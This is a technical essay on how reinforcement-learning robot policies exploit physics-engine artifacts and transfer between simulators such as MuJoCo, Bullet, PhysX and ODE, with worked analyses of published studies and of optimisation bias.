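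Researchers who notice an exploit often have no reason to publish it. Lehman and colleagues write that people in their field usually fix the bug and carry on, and that most of these stories spread only by word of mouth. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. Such a selection favours striking exploits, such as a creature that leaps like a giant grasshopper, over subtle ones, such as a walking robot that gets 5% of its speed from contact errors, even though the subtle ones may be far more common.

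The accounts also rarely include the number of training runs that produced no exploit, so readers cannot tell how often learners find a given fault.

### An experiment that could rank them

A fair comparison would require training controllers for the same task in all five engines, with the same learning algorithm, reward and number of simulated steps. A jumping or hopping robot would suit this well, because extra energy directly increases the reward. The robot should use only hinges, spheres and capsules, as in the 2015 comparison, so that every engine can represent it the same way.

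The researchers would then account for the energy in every episode. If $K$ is the kinetic energy, $U$ is the energy stored in height and springs, and $\tau$ is the motor torques, the unexplained energy is

$$R = \Delta K + \Delta U - \sum_t h\,\tau_t \cdot \tfrac12\left(\dot q_t + \dot q_{t+1}\right)$$

The sum is the work done by the motors. Friction and damping can only remove energy, so a clearly positive $R$ means that the engine added some. A negative $R$ doesn't rule this out, because the losses to friction and damping may exceed the energy the engine added. To detect such a gain, the researchers would have to calculate those losses and add them to $R$.

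The formula averages the two joint velocities because using only one gives the wrong value for work. Suppose a motor starts a joint with inertia $I$ from rest. In one step, the joint reaches a speed of $h\tau/I$ and gains an energy of $h^2\tau^2/2I$. Using only the earlier velocity gives zero work, so the energy appears to have no source. Using only the later velocity gives twice the true work, which could hide an exploit.

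Energy accounting needs extra care in Havok and PhysX. In 2015, Havok's interface couldn't report the angle of a hinge, but researchers can calculate a motor's power from its torque and the relative spin of the two links, which they can get from the motion of the bodies. PhysX's split impulse leaves no extra speed, but pushing a body upwards still adds potential energy. Lifting a 30 kg robot by 5 mm adds about 1.5 joules, so the energy calculation must use the positions that PhysX reports as well as the velocities.

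A simulation can produce free energy without the learner benefiting from it. The researchers should therefore replay each trained policy with a much shorter time step to see how much of the reward disappears, and measure $R$ for untrained policies too. If $R$ is no higher after training, the engine probably leaks energy whatever the robot does. If $R$ rises along with the reward during training, the learner has probably found a way to use the leak.

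Each engine needs many training runs, because HalfCheetah's cartwheels depended on the search method. Researchers would need about 30 runs per engine to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an engine that 10% of learners exploit from one that 40% exploit. They would need about 50 per engine to compare all ten pairs of engines and correct for the number of comparisons. They would also have to repeat the runs at several time steps, because a ranking at 10 ms might not hold at 1 ms.

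An accuracy score would be a poor substitute for reported cases of exploitation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that predict how the ANYmal D robot will move, and trained walking policies inside them. Across nineteen of these simulators, the ranking by short-term prediction accuracy was partly the reverse of the ranking by policy quality. The main tests of whether any check could predict policy quality were inconclusive. A comparison of five engines would provide even less evidence. Of the 120 ways to order them, only the exact order and the four that swap one neighbouring pair would meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

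The 2015 comparison and *SimBenchmark* did not include any learning, but both built the same robots in several engines, which is a large part of the work needed to compare how controllers exploit them. The main additions would be a learning algorithm and a record of what the robots' motors do.

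## Policies trained in one engine and run in another

Several researchers have tested cross-engine transfer, in which they train a policy in one engine and run it in another without retraining. This is simpler than training the same controller in all five engines and counting the exploits, which nobody has done. A policy that depends on one engine's artifacts should do worse in an engine that lacks them. But policies also fail to transfer for more mundane reasons, such as two programs listing the same measurements in a different order, and some of the worst published failures seem more likely to have causes like this.

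### Cart-pole in Bullet, ODE and Gym

In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies on five simple tasks that already had versions in more than one engine. For each combination of task, learning algorithm and version, they trained 100 policies, each from a different random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). They then tested every policy 100 times in every version of its task. They used the same small neural network architecture for all the policies and didn't tune the learning settings.

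In the first task, cart-pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the policy earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre, and the older version of the task stops at 200 points. The experiment used a Bullet version, an ODE version and the original from OpenAI Gym, which needs no physics engine because its equations of motion are a few lines of code. The table gives average scores for two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN.

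| Algorithm and training version | Run in Bullet | Run in Gym | Run in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| PPO, Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| PPO, ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |
| DQN, Bullet | 93 | 10 | 6 |
| DQN, Gym | 9 | 126 | 67 |
| DQN, ODE | 11 | 117 | 112 |

Policies moved between Gym and ODE with some loss, but almost nothing survived a move into or out of Bullet.

Differences in the engines' mechanics are unlikely to be the reason, because cart-pole involves no contact and only two joints. With Gym's constants, the lean of a nearly upright pole grows by 7.9% per 20 ms step under explicit Euler, which Gym uses, and by 8.3% under semi-implicit Euler, which Bullet and ODE use. This difference should have little effect on a policy that corrects the lean at every step.

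The scores suggest a cruder fault, because the DQN policies trained in Bullet lasted 10 steps in Gym, about as long as if the cart had always been pushed the same way. A constant push gives the pole an angular acceleration of about 14.6 rad/s², so the pole passes 12 degrees after roughly 0.17 seconds, or 9 steps.

A mismatch in the order of the observations would produce this result. Google's (2020) copy of the Gym task lists the cart's position and speed first, then the pole's angle and speed. The cart-pole task distributed with PyBullet lists the pole's values first. A policy trained in PyBullet learns to push in the direction the pole is falling. In Gym it would treat the cart's motion as the pole's, so once the cart moved right, the policy would push it further right until the pole fell. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro don't say whether they reordered the observations, so this explanation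 is unconfirmed. Swapping the cart and pole inputs to the trained policies would test it.

The same model file can also produce different results in different engines. According to a comment in a pole-balancing model from *Bullet CartPole simulation files* (rhaps0dy, 2017), Bullet moves a capsule's centre, so the file has to describe the pole differently for Bullet and MuJoCo to agree. If an engine centred the pole's mass on its hinge, gravity would not tip the pole.

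Results differed between seeds, which the averages for Gym and ODE don't show. About half of the DQN policies trained in ODE scored nearly 200 in Gym, but only about 10 of the 100 trained in Gym scored that high in ODE. If half of all seeds transfer, a researcher who tries three has a one in four chance that all three succeed or all three fail.

### Is MuJoCo the best engine to train in?

The other four tasks had versions in both MuJoCo and Bullet. In the two pendulum tasks, a cart balances either one pole or two poles joined end to end. In the other two, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant have to run. DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TRPO are other learning algorithms.

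| Task and algorithm | Trained in MuJoCo, run in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, run in Bullet | Trained in Bullet, run in Bullet | Trained in Bullet, run in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, DDPG | 17 | 105 | 175 | 6 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | 199 | 112 | 182 | 2 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 199 | 130 | 153 | 2 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,762 | 401 | 1,488 | 112 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,709 | 1,141 | 1,855 | 95 |
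| Half-cheetah, TRPO | −1,490 | −1,153 | −452 | −1,985 |
| Ant, TD3 | 600 | 345 | 2,012 | −1,407 |
| Ant, SAC | 138 | 448 | 956 | −155 |

(The paper prints the half-cheetah's 1,153 without a minus sign, but its text puts most of those scores between −500 and −3,000.)

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine for transferring learning to other engines, and that nothing trained in PyBullet generalises. The first claim is broader than the experiment, which transferred MuJoCo policies only to Bullet. In their discussion, they also list the half-cheetah as transferring in both directions, although they had just described its transfer from Bullet as poor.

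A bigger problem is that the Bullet version of the pendulum task gives over 100 points to policies that can barely balance a pole. DDPG failed to learn the task in MuJoCo, where its policies scored 17 out of 200, yet the same policies scored 105 in Bullet. The TD3 policies were nearly perfect in MuJoCo and scored 112 in Bullet. Even with 100 policies in each group, the difference between 112 and 105 could be chance. Most of the 130 points that SAC earned in Bullet may therefore not reflect anything it learned in MuJoCo.

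The scores of 2 in the other direction are also suspicious. A pole that starts almost upright takes more than half a second, or at least a dozen control steps, to fall by itself, so the policies from Bullet did worse than a motionless cart. A wrong sign, a wrong order or a force on the wrong scale would be a more natural explanation than slightly different physics.

The strongest evidence for MuJoCo comes from the double pendulum. PPO policies trained in MuJoCo earned 61% of the native score in Bullet, while those trained in Bullet earned 6% of the native score in MuJoCo. Nobody measured what an untrained policy earns in the Bullet version, so part of the 61% may again be due to the task being easy.

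No group of policies learned to run in the half-cheetah task, so the scores can't show whether running transfers between engines. The task normally rewards forward progress and subtracts a small penalty for using the motors, so a cheetah that stood still would score about zero. Every group in the table scored lower than that, even in the engine it was trained in.

### One ant, two different robots

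Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro acknowledge that most of the Bullet ant's observations are dummy values. These are probably the contact forces. Gym's documentation for the MuJoCo ant lists six force and torque values for each of 14 links, or 84 in total. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of such tasks at once, lists 111 observation values for the older ant and 27 for newer versions without the forces. If the Bullet version fills those 84 places with zeros, about three quarters of its observation values are dummies.

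This would hurt transfer much more in one direction than the other. In a neural network's first layer, training changes each weight in proportion to its input:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \delta_i\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the input and $\delta_i$ is the error signal for the unit it feeds. If $x_j$ is always zero, the weight keeps its random starting value. When the policy moves to MuJoCo, the inputs contain real forces, which 84 sets of random weights turn into noise. A policy moving from MuJoCo to Bullet only loses information, which is usually less damaging. The ant's scores fit this pattern, and the explanation doesn't depend on how either engine computes motion.

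The rewards may differ too. *PyBullet Ant Environment*, a user's notes on one Bullet version, lists just 29 observations. In that version, the ant earns one point for every step in which its body stays off the ground, plus a reward for progress, minus penalties for electricity use and for joints at their limits. An ant that stood still for the usual 1,000 steps would therefore earn close to 1,000 points, while the transferred ants earned 345 and 448.

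Developers sometimes deliberately change a task when they recreate it in another engine. OpenAI released Roboschool, a set of Bullet tasks, because many users couldn't afford the licence MuJoCo then required. The developers also changed the robots to make their motion more realistic. They slowed the two-legged walker, made the ant heavier so that it would usually keep two or more legs on the ground, and based the humanoid's energy penalty on torque multiplied by joint speed. Moving a policy from the MuJoCo ant to the Roboschool ant therefore changes both the robot and the engine.

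The 2020 experiment lacked a control that measured transfer between two independently written versions of a task in the same engine. If a policy lost as much performance there as it does between engines, the programmers' choices in writing the tasks would explain the loss. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that policies don't transfer easily between task packages, but weak evidence about MuJoCo and Bullet themselves.

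### A hand-designed walker in four engines

In *LocoTest* (2011), Giovanni and Yin came much closer to changing only the engine. They took a hand-designed walking controller that other researchers had built on ODE and connected it to PhysX 2.8.4, Bullet 2.78 and Vortex 5.0.1, a commercial engine used in mechanical engineering. They left out Havok for lack of space.

The controller keeps its own copy of the character and computes the joint torques, so each engine receives torques from the same code. The connecting layer translates positions and forces into a common form. A first-year graduate student with no experience of simulation did the work in under four weeks. The student had to handle some awkward differences between the engines, such as PhysX using left-handed axes for most of its joints and ODE needing explicit instructions to create a contact whenever two shapes touched.

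The character walked in every engine in all nine styles tested, from a normal walk to a "drunken" one. Giovanni and Yin measured how far the limbs were, on average, from their positions in the ODE version, as a fraction of body height, over ten cycles after each walk had settled down. For the normal walk, the difference was 0.35% in Vortex, 1.2% in Bullet and 1.9% in PhysX. Most of the other styles differed by less than 10%. The reported difference for the "sneak" style in PhysX is 83%, which is too large for two similar walks. Since the researchers say that the gaits looked alike, the figure may be a misprint or the result of a badly aligned recording.

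The walks differed more at the start. Some characters set off diagonally instead of straight ahead, and the measurement leaves this out.

All these runs used a very short time step of 0.5 ms. The researchers then lengthened it for the normal walk.

| Engine | Longest step at which the simulation was stable | Longest step at which the character kept walking |
|---|---|---|
| ODE | 18 ms | 1.6 ms |
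| PhysX | 150 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Bullet | 100 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Vortex | 35 ms | 1.6 ms |

PhysX kept the simulation stable at the longest time steps but needed the shortest ones for walking. The longest time step that allowed walking differed by less than a factor of two between engines, which suggests that this limit comes mostly from the controller. The controller computes torques explicitly, as the 2015 hand controller for Bullet did, so long time steps make stiff joints unstable in any engine.

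The character also withstood a push. Giovanni and Yin applied about 290 N for a fifth of a second, enough to change a 70 kg person's speed by 0.8 m/s. Four cycles later, its feet were within 4% of body height of their usual path in every engine. ODE, the controller's original engine, had the largest remaining error.

This ability to recover probably explains why the walk transferred, since a new engine acts on a controller like a constant series of small pushes. Learned policies often lack this robustness. OpenAI's developers noted that walkers trained on the older Gym tasks would learn a single repeated motion and often fell after a small push. Giovanni and Yin conclude that the choice of engine isn't crucial for a sufficiently robust controller, and their evidence supports this for flat ground and very short time steps.

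Their timings may also help explain why PhysX's time per step barely depended on the scene in the 2015 comparison. PhysX took 0.30 ms per step for one walking character and 1.57 ms for ten, which implies a fixed overhead of about 0.16 ms per step. In 2015 it took almost exactly that long to simulate five links that touched nothing.

### ANYmal from PhysX to MuJoCo

In *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, researchers trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal C in Isaac Lab, which uses PhysX. The robot kept walking when they ran the policy in MuJoCo 3.3.6. Training took about 11 minutes, with 4,096 copies of the robot simulated at once on flat ground.

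They first had to reorder the joint commands, because MuJoCo's model lists the 12 joints leg by leg, while Isaac Lab groups them by type. They also matched the timing, with 200 physics steps and 50 policy decisions per second in both simulators.

That wasn't enough. The policy doesn't command torques directly. It outputs a target angle $q^{*}$ for each joint, and a simulated spring and damper turn the target into a torque:

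$$\tau = K\,(q^{*} - q) - b\,\dot q$$

With the training stiffness of $K = 40$, the robot became unstable in MuJoCo, and the researchers raised $K$ to 100. Softer springs usually make a simulation more numerically stable, so the instability was presumably the robot falling over rather than the calculation diverging.

They also had to smooth the commands by sending MuJoCo, at each decision, a blend of 20% of the new target and 80% of the previous smoothed one. For a leg swinging twice a second, this filter shrinks the commanded motion by a third and delays it by about 60 ms. Together, the two changes make the torque from a given swing command about 1.7 times as large as in training. The controller that walked in MuJoCo therefore differed somewhat from the one trained in PhysX, although the network's weights were unchanged.

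With these changes, ANYmal walked stably for 25 seconds. The root-mean-square difference between its positions in the two simulators was 0.41 m in one horizontal direction and 0.46 m in the other. If the gaps grew steadily, the speed errors were only about 3 cm/s. The policy observes the robot's velocity but not its position, so it cannot correct such a drift.

The timing of the footsteps transferred well, but the forces didn't. The right front foot peaked at about 400 N in PhysX and 275 N in MuJoCo, and the left front foot at 340 N and 300 N. The right foot therefore had the higher peak in PhysX and the left in MuJoCo, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the robot model, the contacts or something else. Joint angles typically differed by 0.07 to 0.40 radians between the simulators. The hip joints that swing the legs forward and back had the largest errors, but the errors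 repeated with each stride and didn't grow.

The researchers suggest that a policy might exploit slight give in PhysX's joints and then fail with MuJoCo's rigid ones. This is unlikely here because Isaac Lab normally loads such robots as articulations, whose joints can't separate. The motors are a more likely cause. Isaac Lab can simulate ANYmal's motors with either a plain spring and damper or a neural network that imitates the real motors, and the report gives only a "nominal" stiffness of 40. If the training used the network, no single value of $K$ in MuJoCo would reproduce its behavior.

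### Grasping mugs and digging up obstacles

Two transfers from 2026 involved policies that leave the joints to a separate controller.

In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in PhysX to pick up mugs by the handle. The policy chooses small gripper movements 12 times a second, and inverse kinematics converts them into joint angles. It succeeded 93% of the time with upright mugs and 94% with inverted ones. In Newton, its success rate was 85% to 90%, depending on the mug's position and how much the researchers shifted the gripper's starting height.

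The Newton test was easier in one respect. Qiu and colleagues replaced the fingers and handle with simplified collision shapes, and a standard routine lifted the mug once both fingers touched the handle. The test therefore shows that the policy could still find the handle and decide when to close the gripper, but not that a grip learned in PhysX would hold in Newton. Most failures were empty grasps, in which the gripper closed without getting a proper hold.

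Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, used the PhysX-based Isaac Gym to train a policy that digs up buried objects with an excavator. They then tested the policy in OperaSim, a simulator based on the AGX Dynamics engine with a more accurate soil model, and on a real 12-ton excavator. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in both tests.

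The training soil was crude, made of cubes about 20 cm wide that weighed 10 to 30 kg each. Two design features probably compensated for this. The policy outputs only four numbers per scoop (two for position, one for depth and one for drag length), and a fixed program turns them into a bucket path. The policy also observes the ground again after every scoop, so it can correct for an error in the predicted soil motion on the next attempt.

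Kadokawa and colleagues credit domain randomisation, which varies the simulation between training episodes. They varied the soil's friction and mass, the camera's position, and the obstacles' shape, weight and friction. A policy trained without the main variations succeeded less than 20% of the time in OperaSim and on the real machine. But that policy had also trained with a narrower range of obstacles and soil cover, so it might have failed on the test objects in Isaac Gym too. Testing it there on those objects would separate the effect of the new engine from that of the harder task.

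The mug and excavator policies, which choose positions or paths, transferred well, and so did the LocoTest walker, whose controller sends torques at every time step. In all three cases, the same code, or very similar code, turns decisions into motion in both engines. Apart from the walker, the results fit the idea that policies transfer better when they choose positions or paths instead of forces, since the cart-pole policies push directly on the cart and ANYmal's joint targets fall somewhere in between.

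### Finding out why a policy failed

The table lists the main causes of failed transfer in the order in which they are worth checking.

| Cause | Typical symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched interface | Failure within a few steps, or a score below that of a motionless robot | Compare observations in an identical state, then move one motor at a time |
| Actuator model and gains | Sagging, shaking or collapse, even when the interface matches | Hang the robot in the air and compare its response to the same command |
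| Contact response | Correct step timing, but different force peaks, bouncing or sinking | Drop the robot with locked joints, then vary only the contact stiffness |
| Friction | Slipping, turning or drifting, perhaps only in some directions | Tilt gravity until the locked robot slides |
| Integration and time step | Results that change with the physics step | Shorten the step while keeping the policy's timing fixed |

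The order follows the size of the effects in these experiments. Giovanni and Yin matched the interface and the motor torques, and the remaining differences in contact, friction and integration changed most gaits by a few per cent of body height. The ANYmal researchers matched the interface but not the motors, and the robot could not walk until they changed the gains and smoothed the commands. The cart-pole policies, whose interfaces may not have matched, failed almost immediately. No study here varied contact, friction and integration separately, so the order of those three is partly a guess.

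A tester can check the interface with almost no physics by bending one knee by 0.3 radians in both simulators, leaving everything else at rest, and comparing the two lists of observations. Any missing values or differences in order, sign or units show up at once. Sending the same motor command to both simulators shows whether it moves the same joint in the same direction. The two models should also have the same total mass.

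The interface also includes how often the policy acts, and a mismatch there can make transfer work in only one direction. Suppose a policy cancels an unwanted spin $\omega$ with a correction of strength $k$ and holds that correction for a time $T$:

$$\omega' = (1 - kT)\,\omega$$

If $kT$ exceeds 2, every correction overshoots by more than the original error. A policy with $k = 80$ per second works if it acts every 16 ms, where $kT = 1.3$, but fails if it acts every 40 ms, where $kT = 3.2$. Any policy of this kind that works at 40 ms also works at 16 ms. If two engines were compared using these intervals, the one with the 40 ms interval would look much better for training, even if both computed the motion perfectly.

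To compare the actuators, the tester lifts the robot off the ground to remove the effects of contact and friction, then commands a small jump in one joint's angle and records the joint's path in each engine. Stiffness matters a good deal because a policy learns to set targets that the joint never reaches. To hold a load of 20 N·m at a stiffness of 40 N·m/rad, it must set the target half a radian beyond the actual angle. At a stiffness of 100 N·m/rad, the same offset produces 50 N·m. If the damping stays the same, the higher stiffness also cuts the damping ratio by 37%, so the joint oscillates more. The most reliable remedy is to compute the torques outside both engines with the same code, as the LocoTest controller does.

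Over many strides on level ground, the average total upward force on the feet must equal the robot's weight in any engine. If the averages differ between engines, the robot's mass or the way the program records forces is wrong. If the averages agree but the peaks differ, one engine is spreading each landing over a longer time. Either soft contact or the filter on ANYmal's commands could have lowered the peaks in MuJoCo this way. Rerunning the policy with the same filter and a stiffer contact setting would help to separate the two effects.

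Friction doesn't always explain drift. MuJoCo's frictional creep, for example, could cause ANYmal's drift of about 3 cm/s only under a steady sideways pull of around three times gravity, far more than the feet could resist. Ordinary slipping could still be the cause. To measure it, the tester locks the joints and repeats Boeing's slope test by tilting gravity. Tilting gravity diagonally as well shows whether the engine uses a friction pyramid.

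In Bullet and ODE, halving the step for the time-step check makes contacts recover about twice as fast unless the tester also changes ERP, the overlap-correction setting. The 2015 comparison had the same problem. Lowering ERP from 0.2 to about 0.11 keeps the contact response roughly the same. Without that change, a policy that improves with the shorter step may be responding to firmer contact, and the tester will wrongly attribute the improvement to the integrator.

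## Why optimisation widens the gap, and what training in several engines shows

The causes in the last table explain why two engines disagree, but not why a policy usually scores lower in the engine it wasn't trained in. If an engine's errors helped as many policies as they hurt, about half of all policies should score higher in another engine. But training keeps the policies with the highest scores, and these tend to be the ones that the engine's errors favoured. The resulting overestimate of their performance is the optimisation bias.

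### Choosing the highest score

A policy's score in an engine has two parts,

$$S_i = V_i + e_i$$

where $V_i$ is what policy $i$ would score on the real robot and $e_i$ is the engine's error for that policy.

Suppose a training run compares 1,000 policies that are all worth exactly 100 points, and the engine's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 1,000 independent normal draws is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning policy scores about 132. In a second engine, with unrelated errors that also average zero, its expected score is 100. It loses the extra 32 points on average, even if the second engine is no more accurate than the first and neither has a detectable bug.

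Searching more policies increases the bias, but slowly. The highest-scoring of 10 policies is overrated by 1.5 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of a million by 4.9. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real learning algorithms adjust a policy gradually instead of drawing policies at random, and similar policies have similar errors.

Real policies also differ in quality. If their true values have a standard deviation of $\sigma_V$ and the errors have one of $\sigma_e$, errors account for a share $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average. With both standard deviations at 10 points, the winner among 1,000 policies scores 146 and has a true value of 123. Training has found a better policy, but half of its apparent lead comes from error. Late in training, when the remaining candidates are about equally good, almost all further gain in score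 comes from error.

The errors of two engines are usually related. For example, both may treat a rubber foot as rigid. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the policy that scores best in the first engine keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its false lead in the second. The table again uses the 1,000 equally good policies.

| Correlation between the engines' errors | Score in the second engine | Drop between engines | Drop on the real robot |
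|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 116 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 129 | 3 | 32 |

If a policy loses only three points when transferred from one engine to another, the test can't show whether the policy is good or the two engines are wrong in the same way.

### The bias in randomised simulators

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the bias for training with domain randomisation. A learner sees $n$ randomly drawn versions of a simulator. If $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is the average score of policy $\theta$ over those versions and $J(\theta)$ is its average over all possible versions, the bias is

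$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta)$$

The expected bias is never negative, because the highest score in a sample is at least as high as the truly best policy's score in that sample, which on average equals that policy's true value. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected bias never grows as $n$ increases.

They illustrate this with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to be thrown as low as possible by choosing how far to stretch the spring. The height depends on the square of the distance between the chosen stretch and the planet's ideal one. If the planets are equally likely and otherwise alike, the best compromise is halfway between the two ideals, which gives some average height $H$. Someone who instead picks the stretch that worked best over $n$ random visits gets

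$$\text{expected height on those visits} = H\left(1-\tfrac1n\right), \qquad \text{expected height afterwards} = H\left(1+\tfrac1n\right)$$

The choice made after one visit looks perfect but is twice as bad as the best compromise. After ten visits, the choice looks 10% better than the best compromise but is 10% worse.

Muratore and colleagues built a training method on this result. It estimates how far a policy has overfitted to the versions it has seen, and stops training once the estimate is low enough. Policies trained this way worked on a real ball-balancing plate and a real cart-pole without further training.

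The theory assumes that the real robot is one more draw from the same distribution as the training versions. Randomising masses and friction coefficients can't guarantee that, because every version still has the same solver and contact law. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that an earlier study found clear differences when transferring policies between Vortex and Bullet.

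### One robot mapped in Bullet and in reality

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux's *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) provides the best-measured case of optimisation bias in one of the five engines. They built a small four-legged robot with eight motors and simulated it in Bullet. Two parameters controlled the whole gait, which was scored by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

In ten runs of an evolutionary algorithm, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in Bullet but only 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation was 55 mm in Bullet and 425 mm on the robot.

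The gaits varied in only two numbers, so the team could map the whole range with 5,500 trials each on the robot and in Bullet. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real map seems to have only one. The gaits on one simulated peak hardly work on the robot. But many other gaits cover more than 900 mm both in Bullet and on the robot, and each looks similar in the two.

The maps suggest that most of the loss came from the search selecting gaits that Bullet overrated, rather than from Bullet overrating gaits in general. Both maps show a large region of poor gaits, and the best gaits covered about 1,500 mm in both. Bullet simulated many good gaits well, but nothing in the search favoured those over gaits that did well only in simulation. Mouret and colleagues attribute the mismatch to poorly simulated slipping and to unstable gaits that magnify small errors.

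*The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) is based on the hypothesis that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transferability. The method leaves the engine unchanged and uses a few trials on the robot to train a second model, which predicts how closely simulation and reality will agree for a given gait. The search then looks for gaits that are both fast in simulation and likely to transfer.

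This needed only about ten trials on the real robot. The model's only inputs were the distance each simulated gait covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the robot's final heading. The height is useful because simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in Bullet and in reality, and they outperformed those from every other method tested, including 20 trials of direct optimisation on the robot. The approach may be harder to apply to a neural network with thousands of weights, and it requires a real robot.

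### From one-step error to lost return

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, bounds the error in a policy's simulated score. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that suits physics engines. It applies to the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

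Suppose that in one step the engine misplaces the robot by at most $\Delta$, and that the true return changes by at most $L$ per unit of displacement. Let $G$ be the largest possible error in the return. The first step contributes at most $\gamma L\Delta$, and everything after it contributes at most $\gamma G$, so

$$G \le \gamma L\Delta + \gamma G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\Delta$$

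At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. At 0.995 it is 199.

For a legged robot, this bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a robot earns one point for each of 100 steps that it stays standing, so its return can't exceed 100. If a displacement of 1 cm near the tipping point decides whether it recovers or falls, $L$ is about 10,000 points per metre. For an engine with a worst error of 1 mm per step, the bound is then $99 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 990$ points, almost ten times the most the robot could lose.

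The bound is so high because it assumes that every step has the worst error, in the harmful direction, and that the robot is always about to fall. A real policy spends most of its time in easier states, and feedback corrects many of the errors.

An older form of the lemma measures the simulator's error as the probability $\varepsilon$ that the simulated next state differs from the real one. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the resulting error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the standing robot, the bound is $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 495 points at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that such bounds become vacuous at high discount factors because they handle compounding probability errors badly, and derives a tight bound.

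A simple calculation shows how much the compounding matters. If the simulation stays on the real path with probability $1-\varepsilon$ at each step, it is still there after $t$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and only the rest can go wrong:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this gives 83 points instead of 495. But even a tight bound of this kind helps little when comparing physics engines. Two deterministic engines that differ in the tenth decimal place never produce exactly the same next state, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 however similar they are.

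The survey also describes a version that measures the model's error only on the data used to build it. This version has a second term that grows with the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. That term can be large because training changes the policy.

### An accurate simulator that policies could not walk in

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* shows how much this difference can matter. It studies a neural network that imitates the physics of ANYmal D. The network isn't one of the five engines, but the selection problem is the same.

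The auditor, Joyjeet Singh, first rebuilt the published network from 200 seconds of recorded walking. Policies trained in three rebuilt versions earned simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original. In a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, the three policies with higher returns fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the original fell in 10% of episodes.

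The recording contains no falls, so the networks had none to learn from. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes for policies that always fell in MuJoCo. Those policies also produced states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original developers' policy.

Singh then trained new networks on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data that included falls and random motion. The table compares the errors of the best new network and the original, in standard deviations of the data.

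| | Original network | Trained on 6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error one step ahead | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error 8 steps ahead | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error 100 steps ahead | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error 368 steps ahead | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Simulated falls by the developers' policy | 0% | 39% |

The new network predicts MuJoCo's motion better for two seconds, but a policy that walks well in MuJoCo keeps falling when simulated by the network. Singh also adjusted 18 copies of the original network with small amounts of MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted better one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. In one set-up, 20 training updates were enough to ruin a copy.

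Some of the failures have ordinary causes. Singh reports scaling the new networks' inputs badly and stopping their training early. The evidence is also limited to one robot and one gait, with no hardware tests. But the prediction errors were measured on recorded commands, whereas a policy in training chooses its own commands, so low error on the recordings did not guarantee low error in the states that training would reach.

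### Evolving one gait in several engines

If optimisation bias causes much of the gap, scoring each policy in several engines should reduce it, because a policy then needs favourable errors in all of them. For $n$ engines whose errors have the same size and a correlation of $\rho$, choosing the best average of 1,000 equally good policies leaves a bias of

$$3.24\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

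in standard deviations of one engine's error. Four unrelated engines halve the bias, to 1.62. With a correlation of 0.5, four engines leave 2.56, and even infinitely many leave 2.29.

Boeing tried this on Andy 2, a two-legged robot about 35 cm tall. He used a genetic algorithm to evolve its gait over 500 generations and tested each gait in several engines. Novodex (an early name for PhysX) consistently gave higher scores than ODE, so he rescaled the scores before adding them. A gait that met a stopping condition in any engine, such as a fall, scored zero overall, so unlike with an average, a high score in one engine couldn't make up for a fall in another.

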